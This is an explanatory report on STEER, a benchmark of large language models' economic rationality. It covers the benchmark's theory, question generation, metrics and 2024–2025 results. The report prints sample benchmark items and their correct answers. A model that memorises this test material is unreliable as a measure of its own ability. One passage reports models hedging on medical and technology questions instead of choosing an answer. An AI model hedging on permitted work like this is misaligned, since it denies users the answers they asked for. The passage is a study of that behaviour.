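# STEER: a benchmark for the economic rationality of large language models

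## What is STEER, and what does it count as economically rational?

STEER, short for Systematic and Tuneable Evaluation of Economic Rationality, is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, for measuring how well large language models make economic decisions. A large language model is a program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Six researchers built STEER: Narun Raman, Taylor Lundy and Kevin Leyton-Brown of the University of British Columbia, Samuel Amouyal of Tel Aviv University, Yoav Levine of Stanford and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel. They posted a first version of their paper in February 2024 and presented the finished version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna that July.

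By 2024, developers were already turning language models into "agents", systems that make choices on a user's behalf, in areas such as personal finance and medical diagnosis. A developer had to decide which model to use, how to instruct it and whether to have it reason in writing first. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2024) explained in *STEER* that developers had no broad method for testing whether the resulting agent decided well enough to be trusted. Existing tests of decision-making were narrow. In *Rationality Report Cards*, a 2024 talk on the project, Leyton-Brown said each had between two and five tasks.

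STEER draws on economics, which has a long-established theory of how a decision-maker should choose. The benchmark divides that theory into small skills, called "elements" of rationality, and tests them one at a time. Examples include ignoring money that is already gone and finding the winner of an election under a given voting rule.

### Expected utility and the four axioms

The theory starts from utility, a number that measures how much an outcome is worth to the agent. When a choice has an uncertain outcome, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the choice's expected utility, and a rational agent picks the choice with the highest expected utility.

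John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification for this rule in the 1940s. They considered an agent that chooses between gambles and proved that it acts as if maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
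- Continuity: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers "a 30% chance of A, otherwise C" to "a 30% chance of B, otherwise C", whatever C is and whatever the percentage.

The axioms rule out incoherent preferences but allow different tastes. For example, an agent may care less about its second $10,000 than about its first. Such an agent is risk-averse, meaning it will give up some money on average to avoid uncertainty. Risk neutrality further assumes that utility rises linearly with money, so a gamble is worth exactly its average payoff. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for the simplest case, a choice between a sure amount S and a probability p of gaining G. A risk-neutral agent gambles whenever p times G is more than S.

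### The four settings

Raman and colleagues arrange their elements in a taxonomy, grouping them into "modules" and the modules into four "settings". They put the total at 64 elements and wrote questions for 49 of them. But the appendix of the published paper defines only 61, and Leyton-Brown counts 60 in his talk. The taxonomy has grown since. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker* (2025), a notice from a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada for a talk on STEER, mentions 124 elements.

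**Foundations** (14 elements in the appendix) covers arithmetic, optimization, probability, logic and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe. In one example, a rugby player named Tom scores in 55% of his matches. He plays weaker teams 27% of the time and scores in 79% of those matches. If Tom has just scored, the probability that he was facing a weaker team is 0.79 × 0.27 ÷ 0.55, or about 39%, by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In a theory-of-mind example, Sam leaves a ball in his basket, and Anne moves it to her box while he is out. Sam will look in the basket, because he does not know about the move. Researchers had already studied most of these skills in language models, but STEER includes them because the economic elements depend on them.

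**Decisions in single-agent environments** (18 elements) concerns an agent whose results depend on its own choice and on chance. Some elements come from the vNM axioms. Others consist of avoiding a well-known human bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy, which is the habit of continuing with a project because of what it has already cost. In the paper's example, a manager has spent $500,000 on a project. Finishing it would cost another $800,000, and the revised forecast puts its revenue at $700,000. The manager should abandon it, because finishing would lose a further $100,000 and the first $500,000 is gone either way.

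Sometimes the rational choice is to continue a project. In two cases from Leyton-Brown's talk, a company has spent $700 million on a project that will now bring in only $473 million. If finishing costs another $500 million, the company should stop. If finishing costs another $400 million, it should continue, because it will recover $73 million more than it still has to spend. An agent that has only learned to abandon a project whenever a story mentions past spending gets the second case wrong.

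**Decisions in multi-agent environments** (14 elements) covers game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Raman and colleagues give the example of a company and its competitor, which must each decide whether to spend on marketing. In each cell below, the first number is the company's payoff and the second is its competitor's.

| | Competitor spends | Competitor does not spend |
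|---|---|---|
| Company spends | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
| Company does not spend | 0, 10 | 3, 3 |

If the competitor doesn't spend, the company gets 10 by spending and 3 by holding back, so spending is its best response, meaning the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does. If the competitor does spend, the company gets 5 by spending and 0 by holding back, so spending is again the best response. Spending is therefore a dominant strategy, one that beats the alternatives whatever the others do. Holding back is a dominated strategy because spending always gives the company a higher payoff.

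The competitor faces the same payoffs and should also spend. When both spend, neither can gain by changing its own decision alone, since the payoff of a company that stopped spending would drop from 5 to 0. A combination of choices with that property is a Nash equilibrium. STEER has a separate element for each of these ideas, and another for reading the correct payoff from the table.

Later modules in this setting add sequential moves, endless repetition and hidden information. In one example, a buyer wants a painting that is equally likely to be good or bad, and only the seller knows which. A good painting is worth 5 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, and a bad one is worth nothing to either. The seller will accept less than 1 only for a bad painting, but will accept 1 for either kind. The buyer should therefore offer 1, because the painting is worth 2.5 to the buyer on average.

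**Decisions on behalf of other agents** (15 elements) puts the decision-maker in charge of a group. It covers voting rules, fair division and mechanism design, which means writing rules so that self-interested people behave in a desired way. One voting example uses the Borda count, which, with three candidates, gives 2 points to each voter's first choice, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. In the paper's election, 413 voters rank A > B > C, 176 rank B > A > C, and 123 rank A > C > B.

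- A scores 413 × 2 + 176 × 1 + 123 × 2 = 1,248.
- B scores 413 × 1 + 176 × 2 = 765.
- C scores 123.

A wins under the Borda rule. A also has the most first choices, so an agent that counted only those would get the right answer by accident.

The mechanism design examples are harder to answer without understanding them. In one, the second-highest bidder in an auction wins and pays their own bid, and the agent must decide whether bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. They do not, because if three bidders value the item at $100, $80 and $50 and all bid honestly, the $100 bidder loses. By bidding $79, that bidder would come second, win and gain $21.

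### How the axioms become elements

For some elements, the vNM axioms determine the right answer from the agent's preferences alone. For example, someone who prefers tennis to running and running to swimming should choose tennis over swimming.

The match between the axioms and the elements is looser than the names suggest. STEER has no element for continuity. That is probably a small loss, because, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes, continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options. (Tak and colleagues do include continuity in their own test of the axioms.)

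The mismatch with the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms is bigger for independence. STEER has two elements with that name, one for certain outcomes and one for gambles, and both test whether adding a third option changes a choice between the first two. In the paper's example, a shopper is choosing between a phone of quality 90 for $1,000 and a phone of quality 100 for $1,250 when a salesperson mentions a third phone, of quality 80, for $1,100. The third phone is worse and more expensive than the first, so it gives the shopper no reason to switch between the other two. Any agent with a fixed ranking of the phones will pass. The vNM independence axiom instead concerns preferences between two gambles when each is mixed with a third outcome.

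The element closest to the real axiom is instead called "avoidance of the certainty effect". In its example, the agent first chooses between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45, then between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45. The second choice divides both chances by four, which is equivalent to mixing each original option with a 75% chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, an agent that takes the sure $30 in the first choice must also take the 25% chance of $30 in the second.

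Human subjects often switch because they give extra weight to certainty. No utility function is consistent with both choices. With the utility of nothing set at zero, taking the sure $30 means that the utility of $30 is more than 0.8 times the utility of $45. Taking the 20% chance of $45 means that 0.2 times the utility of $45 is more than 0.25 times the utility of $30. Multiplying the second inequality by four makes 0.8 times the utility of $45 more than the utility of $30, which contradicts the first.

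### Fixing an answer when the axioms allow several

Many economic questions have no single rational answer. Raman and colleagues handle some of them by specifying which solution they want. In one example, the agent must maximize its expected salary when choosing between a job that pays $82,500 and one that pays $75,000 with a 50% chance of a $20,000 bonus. The second job is correct because its expected salary is $85,000, even though a cautious person might prefer the first. Similarly, in questions about games and elections, they can ask for a Nash equilibrium or a Borda winner without arguing that people ought to play equilibria or use Borda counts.

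A question can specify the kind of solution required and still have more than one correct answer. In another example, two drivers are heading towards each other, and each must go left or right. They do well if both go left or both go right, and badly otherwise. Each of those matching choices is a Nash equilibrium, so a multiple-choice question of this kind works only if its options include just one of them. The appendix also illustrates Copeland's method, a voting rule that awards a point for every head-to-head win, with an election in which two candidates tie.

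Where the question names no goal and the axioms still allow several answers, STEER assumes that utility is linear in money, which makes the answer key contestable in these cases. The appendix illustrates "avoidance of risk-averse behavior" with two investments, one that returns $10,000 for certain and one with a 50% chance of $25,000 and a 50% chance of nothing. The question is only which investment the agent should choose. The gamble averages $12,500, so a risk-neutral agent takes it, and STEER counts that as correct.

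An agent whose utility is the square root of the prize values the sure $10,000 at 100 and the gamble at half the square root of 25,000, or about 79. It therefore takes the sure sum and is marked wrong, though it obeys every vNM axiom. It also passes the certainty-effect test. It values the sure $30 at 5.48 and the 80% chance of $45 at 5.37, so it chooses the $30. Cutting both chances to a quarter cuts both values to a quarter, so it still prefers the $30 option.

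The example also leaves out how much the agent already owns, which matters if the square root applies to its total wealth and not to the prize alone. In that case, an agent with less than $5,625 should take the sure sum, and one with more should gamble. This partly supports the authors' choice, because linear utility is a good approximation to most sensible utility functions when the stakes are small next to the decision-maker's wealth, as they are for a large firm making routine investments. It is a poor approximation for a household risking its savings.

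### Is ambiguity aversion a mistake?

A second dispute concerns unknown probabilities. STEER treats ambiguity aversion, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, as a bias to avoid. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "not red" than on "not black". The first choice makes sense only if they think there are fewer than 30 black balls, and the second only if they think there are more. (The published paper prints the second pair the wrong way round, which turns the inconsistent choices into consistent ones.)

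No one violates the vNM axioms here, because those axioms deal with gambles whose probabilities the agent knows. The inconsistency is with Leonard Savage's later theory of subjective expected utility, which requires the agent to act on a single set of its own probabilities. Andrews, an economist at MIT, thinks that standard may be too narrow, and writes that ambiguity aversion and other departures from it "may be reasonable or desirable". Andrews points to an alternative that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for in 1989, in which the agent considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each option by its expected utility in the worst case.

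This rule produces the common pattern in the urn example. A bet on red wins one time in three, while a bet on black might never win. A bet on "not red" wins two times in three, while a bet on "not black" might win only one time in three. So the agent picks red and then "not red", and both choices are consistent with its rule.

A drawback of the rule is that the same agent would pay nothing for a ticket on black and nothing for a ticket on yellow, even though the two tickets together win two times in three. That much caution is more worthwhile when the worst case is worse, so a model advising on an untested drug has better reason for it than one picking a restaurant. STEER's answer is a defensible convention, but an agent that departs from it has not necessarily reasoned badly.

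Raman and colleagues write that they aligned STEER's answers with the vNM axioms and linear utility because this gave readers "an easily understood reference point", and that they do not think these answers are right in every circumstance. Users decide which elements count and what behavior earns credit. Raman and colleagues mention one rubric that would give a model good grades for behaving as much like a human as possible, biases included.

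That is a fair reply to the complaint that STEER imposes one attitude to risk on everyone, but it helps less with the square-root agent. This agent values a 50% chance of $25,000 the same as a sure $6,250, so it would take a sure $10,000 over the gamble but would gamble rather than take a sure $5,000. The standard scoring marks the first choice wrong, and a rubric that always rewarded caution would mark the second wrong. To grade both correctly, a user would have to recompute the answers from the agent's own utility function.

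## How does STEER turn the theory into questions and grades?

STEER scores a model on a single element, such as "maximize expected utility", using hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one correct option, and a rule for marking the answers.

### Writing the questions

Writing that many questions by hand would be impractical, so Raman and colleagues wrote a few and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo generate the rest. For each kind of question, a person wrote a template consisting of an example question to imitate and instructions on what a good question must contain, such as a probability for every outcome.

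Leyton-Brown shows a template for maximizing expected utility in his talk. The example question offers two card games. One has an entry fee, a chance of a prize and a chance of winning nothing. The other is similar but adds a chance of losing money. Every number is a labelled blank. The instructions tell GPT-4 Turbo to write one more question of the same kind, keep the story brief and leave the numbers blank. It produced one version about slot machines and another about carnival games. The slot-machine version has a fixed 30% chance where there should be a blank. Errors like this are one reason the authors ran a program to remove badly formatted questions.

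Filling in the blanks differently can also change the correct answer. The template for the sunk cost fallacy has four blanks: the money already spent, the original revenue forecast, the revised forecast and the cost of finishing. Changing either of the last two can change the correct answer from abandoning the project to finishing it, as in the pair of cases from Leyton-Brown's talk.

The authors generated 24,500 questions for 49 elements, an average of 500 each. They checked 2,450 of them by hand, and two validators judged 98.54% of the sample valid. The lowest rate for any element was 97%, for avoidance of the endowment effect, which is the habit of valuing a thing more once one owns it. (The paper's account of the sample is inconsistent. It describes 100 checks for every combination of element, domain and grade, but 2,450 checks come to only 50 per element.)

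If the unchecked questions are flawed at the same rate as the sample, about 360 of the 24,500 are flawed. That hardly affects a comparison between models that get 40% and 60% right, but it could determine which of two models scoring about 98% ranks higher.

A bigger limitation is that the questions are not independent. The 500 or so questions for each element are variations on just 10 to 40 templates. A model that misreads the wording of one template may get all of its variants wrong, so a score is less precise than one from 500 independent questions would be.

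GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the 14 models tested, and a model might find questions easier in its own wording. The same group later extended the approach in *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) to supply and demand and other parts of microeconomics where no single participant can move prices. They mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the questions, and found that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead did not change how well models performed, which gives some reassurance.

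STEER-ME also has a more elaborate way of producing questions, called auto-STEER:

1. A person writes templates with labelled blanks.
2. A language model rewrites each template for other subjects, and people check and edit the results by hand.
3. The model rewrites these again from other perspectives, such as "you" or "she". After these two rounds of rewriting, a question about a woman buying textbooks has a counterpart about a man buying hockey sticks.
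4. It then makes many variants of each, changing the wording and the objects but keeping the subject area and the perspective.
5. A program fills the blanks with random but sensible numbers and calculates the correct answer.

The researchers checked 500 of the resulting templates for each element and judged 99.88% valid. The program can always draw new numbers, so the researchers can replace questions that a model may have seen during training.

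### Domains and grade levels

STEER's templates for an element differ in domain (the question's subject matter) and grade level (its difficulty). The earlier question about choosing between a fixed salary and a lower one with a possible bonus is in the job-offers domain at grade 3.

A grade 4 question for the same element is about two drugs. Drug X has a 35% chance of saving 1,500 patients and a 65% chance of worsening the health of 500. Drug Y has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 and a 50% chance of worsening the health of 1,000. This question is harder because both options have two possible outcomes, while the job with the fixed salary has only one. On average, X saves 525 patients and harms 325, and Y saves 500 and harms 500. X does better on both counts, so a decision-maker who goes by averages should pick it, however they weigh a patient saved against a patient harmed.

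Grades run from 1 to 13, although the results also include a grade 0 for the Foundations setting. Within an element, a higher grade usually means a bigger problem of the same kind. Arithmetic questions go from grade 1 to grade 2 as the numbers get longer, and Leyton-Brown's example for transitivity goes from three objects to four. Questions on Nash equilibrium range from grade 8 to grade 11.

Comparing grades across elements is harder. Raman and colleagues tried to keep difficulty similar within each grade, but they call their choices "obviously somewhat arbitrary". They had no data on how people score on the questions and left a human baseline to future work. Oddly, they give dominant strategies as an example of grade 5 and best response as an example of grade 9. They define a dominant strategy as a best response to everything the opponent might do, so the grade 5 concept depends on the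 grade 9 one.

The mix of topics also changes with the grade. Many grade 9 questions involve games set out in tables, so a model that does badly there may have trouble with tables rather than with difficult decisions in general.

### Putting the questions to a model

In the basic procedure, a model receives a scenario with a set of options and picks one option. The authors set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero, so that the model gives the answer it assigns the highest probability. They also tried two common ways of improving a model's answers.

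The first is self-explanation, in which the model writes out its reasoning. In the "separate" version, the authors call the model twice. They first give it the question and the options and ask for an explanation, then give it only the options and ask it to choose, presumably with the explanation still in its context. In the "together" version, they call the model once and ask for both the explanation and the choice.

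The second is few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question. STEER uses up to five examples from the same domain and grade level as the question, or fewer if five would make the prompt too long for the model.

Both versions of self-explanation show the model the options before it starts to reason, so it can work backwards from them. In STEER-ME, Raman and colleagues added a "hidden" version, in which the model has to explain its reasoning before it sees any options. They call the ordinary version "shown".

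### Accuracy

The simplest metric is exact-match accuracy, the fraction of questions answered correctly. Accuracy is hard to compare across tests, because random guessing gets 50% with two options and 25% with four.

Normalized accuracy is meant to correct for this. Raman and colleagues describe it as follows:

Normalized accuracy = (exact-match accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ guessing rate

This formula is almost certainly a mistake. The authors write that scores fall between −1 and 1, and they read a score of about 0.33 as closing a third of the gap between random guessing and perfect answers. For that reading to be right, the formula has to divide by the size of the gap, which is 1 minus the guessing rate:

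Normalized accuracy = (exact-match accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

With two options, the guessing rate and the gap are both 50%, so the formulas agree. With four options they do not.

| Options | Exact-match accuracy | Score by the stated formula | Score by the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four | 62.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Four | 100% | 3 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the model's accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, but only the corrected formula gives both rows the same score. The choice of formula also affects averages. Suppose a model gets every question right on a four-option element and every question wrong on a two-option element. The stated formula gives it 3 and −1, which average to 1, supposedly the highest possible score. The corrected formula gives it 1 and −1, which average to 0.

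It is unclear from the paper whether the error is only in the text or also in the calculations. From here on, this report uses "normalized accuracy" as the authors do when interpreting their results, where 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score.

A score below 0 means that a model did worse than guessing. The model may have systematically chosen wrong options, or it may have put some of its probability on text that matches none of the options, which can make it look worse than a random guesser. Raman and colleagues describe this second possibility in STEER-ME, a later benchmark, where they corrected for it by counting only the probabilities on valid options.

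### Calibration

A developer may also want to know whether a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. STEER measures this by expected calibration error. The calculation sorts answers into ten bins by the probability that the model gave to its chosen option: 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin, it takes the difference between the model's average confidence and its actual accuracy, ignoring the sign. It then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the questions:

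Expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of questions × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 80% of them right. It answers another 40 with an average confidence of 65% and gets 55% right. If each group falls in a single bin, the model's error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, so its confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average.

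A model can have a low calibration error without being competent. One that guesses between two options and reports 50% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. The metric also requires the model's probabilities, which developers do not always provide. For three of the models in STEER-ME, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers could see only the chosen answer.

### Robustness across domains

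Domain robustness is a model's exact-match accuracy in its worst domain. If a model gets 90% of an element's questions right in gambling, 85% in job offers and 60% in medicine, its domain robustness on that element is 60%.

Taking the minimum is sensible for a user who doesn't know what subjects will come up, but it exaggerates a model's weakness when each domain has few questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of four domains, and it answers 100 independent questions in each. Its lowest score will be about 76% on average, purely by chance, and with more domains it would be lower. STEER uses as many domains as make sense for each element, so scores on two elements can differ partly because the elements have different numbers of domains.

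### The dependency graph

STEER's last metric concerns the dependencies between elements. For example, playing a best response requires maximizing utility, which requires finding the maximum of a function and computing an expected value. Raman and colleagues recorded these dependencies in a graph that links each element to the simpler ones it requires.

Their main example is the iterated removal of dominated strategies. A player first rules out actions that are never a best response, then checks whether this rules out any of the opponent's actions too. The appendix illustrates the element with the game below. The agent chooses a column and the opponent chooses a row. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

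| | Agent plays K | Agent plays L | Agent plays M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays K | 13, 12 | 5, 3 | 11, 1 |
| Opponent plays L | 2, 3 | 6, 12 | 15, 1 |
| Opponent plays M | 3, 2 | 9, 9 | 17, 4 |

The agent should never play L, because M gives it a higher payoff whatever the opponent does: 11 instead of 5, 15 instead of 6, and 17 instead of 9. The opponent might consider its own L, which gives it 12 if the agent plays L. But an opponent who knows that the agent is rational can rule out the agent playing L. The opponent's best reply to K is K, which gives it 12, and its best reply to M is M, which gives it 4, so it has no reason to play L either.

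To solve such a problem, a model has to read the table, compare payoffs, find dominated strategies, work out best responses and keep track of what the other player believes. The dependency graph for a simpler version, where each player has two actions, includes all of these skills. Finding dominated strategies depends in turn on transitivity and on ignoring irrelevant alternatives, which STEER calls independence.

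Dependency robustness measures whether a model does better on an advanced element than on the simpler ones beneath it. The calculation takes every prerequisite on which the model has a lower score than on the advanced element, and adds up the differences. Here is an example with invented scores, leaving out the deeper prerequisites:

| Element | Invented score | Amount below 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated removal of dominated strategies | 0.60 | |
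| Interpreting the table | 0.80 | none |
| First-order false belief | 0.70 | none |
| Best response | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Avoiding dominated strategies | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Transitivity | 0.90 | none |
| Independence | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.30. Despite the metric's name, a higher number is worse. The authors reason that a model that can do the advanced task but not its parts may fail when the same problem is worded differently.

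The metric needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that fails completely at the advanced element but does better on all its prerequisites gets a perfect score of 0. Elements with more prerequisites can also have larger totals, so the metric is better for comparing two models on one element than for comparing two elements.

The graph also helps check the questions. Iterated removal is a prerequisite for finding a pure Nash equilibrium, one in which no player randomizes, yet models did worse on iterated removal than on finding the equilibrium. Raman and colleagues concluded that their Nash questions did not adequately represent games that a player can solve by removing dominated strategies.

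### Building a report card

A user of STEER's website assembles a report card by choosing a model, a range of grades, a set of domains and a metric. The paper's sample card covers GPT-3.5 Turbo on grades 2 to 8 in all domains, scored by normalized accuracy, with one solved example in each prompt. The card gives an overall score, then a score for each setting, and the user can open a setting to see its modules. There are also ready-made selections, including one for single-agent decisions in medicine and one that measures how closely a model matches human biases.

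These choices can change which model comes out on top. Suppose two models have the following invented accuracies on one element.

| | Gambling | Job offers | Medicine | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 90% | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| Model B | 78% | 75% | 72% | 75% | 72% |

A user who compares average scores will prefer Model A. A user who wants a model that performs reasonably well in every subject, or a hospital that selects only the medical questions, will prefer Model B. Raman and colleagues still rank the models overall, with a report card that averages scores across the whole benchmark.

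## What did STEER find in 2024, and how have later models done?

In early 2024, Raman and colleagues tested 14 models, from a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama to GPT-4 Turbo, one of the strongest models then available. (Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and models with more of them are usually more capable.) The experiment used 134,750 test questions, five and a half times the 24,500 that the team generated, probably because the total counts a question again when the prompt changes. Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the scores are not a guide to what current models can do.

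### The 2024 scores

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.61% | 0.3302 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.69% | 0.3071 |
| Llama-2 70b | 41.73% | 0.2897 |

GPT-4 Turbo closed about a third of the gap between random guessing and a perfect score, while one of the small models did worse than guessing. On average, GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by only two percentage points, although the paper's text describes a large lead. The results table covers 13 models instead of 14 because it omits the chat version of Llama-2 70b.

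Llama-2's scores look wrong. With a guessing rate of about 45%, the exact-match scores of both GPT models convert to roughly their normalized scores. Llama-2's two scores are consistent only if the guessing rate was about 18%, although all three models should have faced the same questions. Differences in how well the models handle two-option and four-option questions could explain some of the mismatch, but hardly all of it. Llama-2's normalized accuracy appears close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but this is weak evidence that the two models performed similarly.

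Scores fell as the grade level rose. On the easiest questions, models scored about three quarters of the way from chance to a perfect score. From grade 9 up, they scored at chance level. Grade 9 includes best response, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored −0.121, which is below chance and equals about 44% correct if the questions had two options.

Even the better game theory scores were doubtful, because the dependency graph had shown that the questions on pure Nash equilibrium were a weak test. A model can sometimes find an equilibrium without working out a best response. In the game with two drivers, for example, it could look for the outcome with the highest total payoff.

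### Biases and prompts

Models also showed some human biases. The score for avoiding the certainty effect was only 0.079, barely better than guessing, and the score for avoiding the reflection effect was 0.390. The reflection effect is the tendency to avoid risk with gains but take risks with losses. For example, many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a sure loss of $3,000.

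Self-explanation raised the certainty-effect score from 0.079 to 0.508 and the reflection-effect score from 0.390 to 0.865. On two-option questions, those gains would be equivalent to going from 54% to 75% correct and from 70% to 93%. Self-explanation likely helped because STEER's correct answers to these questions come from comparing expected values, and a model that writes out the multiplication is less likely to rely on how a gamble is worded.

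Adding solved examples to the prompt also helped, up to about three examples. Results were noisier in the medical domain than elsewhere. Developers train models to be careful with medical advice, which may make them hedge when a question requires them to pick an option.

### Newer models on the same questions

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to repeating the experiment. They gave six models 50 questions from each of 48 STEER categories and asked the models to reason step by step. One was a reasoning model, which is trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before every answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained this 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its much larger R1. The table gives exact-match accuracy for STEER's four settings.

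| Model | Foundations | Single-agent | Multi-agent | On behalf of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 84.1% | 62.5% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 7B | 89.6% | 75.1% | 63.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 87.5% | 77.5% | 51.4% | 68.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 82.8% | 79.8% | 37.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.3% | 75.6% | 37.7% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 61.9% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 56.9% |

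These figures can't be compared directly with the 2024 averages, because the prompts and the mix of questions differ. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was tested in both experiments, and in the later one GPT-4o beat it by 29 points in Foundations and 25 in the multi-agent setting. The small DeepSeek model beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by similar margins in both, which suggests that training a model to reason can make up for small size.

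GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model scored nearly the same on multi-agent decisions overall, but their strengths differed. GPT-4o did better on enforceability (82.4% to 22.2%), which is about whether the threat of punishment can sustain a given set of payoffs in a repeated game. The DeepSeek model did better on subgame-perfect equilibrium (85.7% to 58.8%), in which every player's plan must be the best one from each point in the game onwards. With about 50 questions in each category, differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

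GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model both did badly on trigger strategies, scoring 17.6% and 21.7%. In a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until the other side cheats and then punishes it. The questions may be partly at fault. In one that Zhou and colleagues print, two firms can collude on a high price or compete. Each earns about $98,000 if both collude, but a firm that breaks the agreement earns only $77,000. If both compete, each earns $43,000, and a firm that colludes while its rival competes earns $56,000. Colluding is therefore a dominant strategy, and neither firm needs the threat of punishment to keep to the agreement. The randomly chosen numbers have removed the temptation to cheat that the question is supposed to be about. Zhou and colleagues call STEER's game theory questions "noisier" and add games from another dataset.

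They also showed that training can improve a model's performance. They trained the DeepSeek model on 868 correct worked solutions from a larger model, then rewarded it for right answers on 1,800 questions, most of them from the STEER categories that had been hardest for models. On 300 questions that were not in its training, its correct answers rose from 145 to 186. When it played ten simple games against itself, it reached a Nash equilibrium 69% of the time, up from 59%, although the training had included no live play.

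A search for runs of the original STEER on models from 2026 found none.

### Near misses in microeconomics

STEER-ME, the follow-up benchmark on supply and demand, shows in more detail where models from 2024 went wrong. Its 58 elements range from calculating how much a shopper will buy to measuring the harm done by a monopoly. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 21,000 questions. To limit the cost, they tested most commercial models on 35 elements, the open-source models on 20, and OpenAI's o1-preview on only 13.

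o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the most accurate on all 13 elements. It did well even on two kinds of profit maximization where every other model scored close to chance. Among the other models, none was consistently the best.

Many of the other models' errors were what Raman and colleagues call "near-miss" solutions, which correctly solve a different and often simpler problem. Their clearest example involves two kinds of demand. Marshallian demand is what a shopper buys to get the most utility from a fixed budget, while Hicksian demand is the cheapest set of goods that gives a fixed level of utility.

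Suppose a shopper's utility is the number of apples times the number of loaves of bread they buy. An apple costs $1 and a loaf costs $4. With $40, the shopper gets the most utility, 100, by buying 20 apples and 5 loaves. That is also the cheapest way to reach 100, so the two kinds of demand agree. Now suppose the price of a loaf rises to $16.

- Marshallian demand keeps the budget at $40. The shopper buys 20 apples and 1.25 loaves, and utility falls to 25.
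- Hicksian demand keeps utility at 100. The shopper buys 40 apples and 2.5 loaves, which costs $80.

When asked for Hicksian demand without a list of options to choose from, GPT-4o gave the Marshallian answer in about 51% of its errors, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 49%. The shares were lower for two smaller models, at 23% for GPT-4o mini and 15% for Claude 3 Haiku. An adviser working out how much compensation a household needs after a price rise would need the Hicksian answer, and the Marshallian one would be plausible but wrong.

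The researchers could identify the mistake only when a model reached the correct Marshallian answer, so they did not count cases where a model chose the wrong method and then made an algebra error. The result therefore does not show that weaker models understood the question better. The stronger models' errors were more coherent, which makes them harder for a user to notice.

Models made a similar mistake when planning spending over time. Suppose someone will receive $100 in one year and $100 in two, and money loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting. The income is worth $90 plus $81, or $171, today. Treating all $200 as arriving in one year gives $180. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made this kind of error in 36% of its wrong answers on the element. GPT-4o more often used a formula that ignores the person's aversion to risk, doing so in 43% of its wrong answers.

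Other failures involved simple geometry. A monopolist sells less than a competitive market would, and the value of the lost trades is called deadweight loss. If buyers will take 100 − P units at price P, and each unit costs $20 to make, a competitive market sells 80 units at $20. A monopolist maximizes profit by selling 40 at $60. The loss is the area of a triangle, half of 40 × 40, or $800. Apart from o1-preview, none of the commercial models could calculate such losses consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the same wrong formula in nearly 44% of its answers. GPT-4o also misread the cost of making an extra unit, and sometimes combined that error with a wrong formula.

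Weak math skills explain part of the pattern. Many economic questions have one version with linear functions and a harder one with exponents. Models that did better on a basic test of exponents lost less accuracy between the linear and harder versions, with a correlation of 0.77.

The subject matter of a question usually made little difference to accuracy, but there were exceptions. On the first welfare theorem, which states conditions under which a competitive market wastes nothing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 66 points lower on questions about technology than on those about consumer goods. Raman and colleagues think the model recognized questions about apples and mugs as textbook economics problems, but treated the technology questions as real situations and gave equivocal answers.

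### Reasoning and the axioms

The success of o1-preview suggests that reasoning before answering helps with economic problems. Tak and colleagues looked at whether it also makes a model's choices more consistent. They tested several families of models, with and without reasoning, on each of the four vNM axioms:

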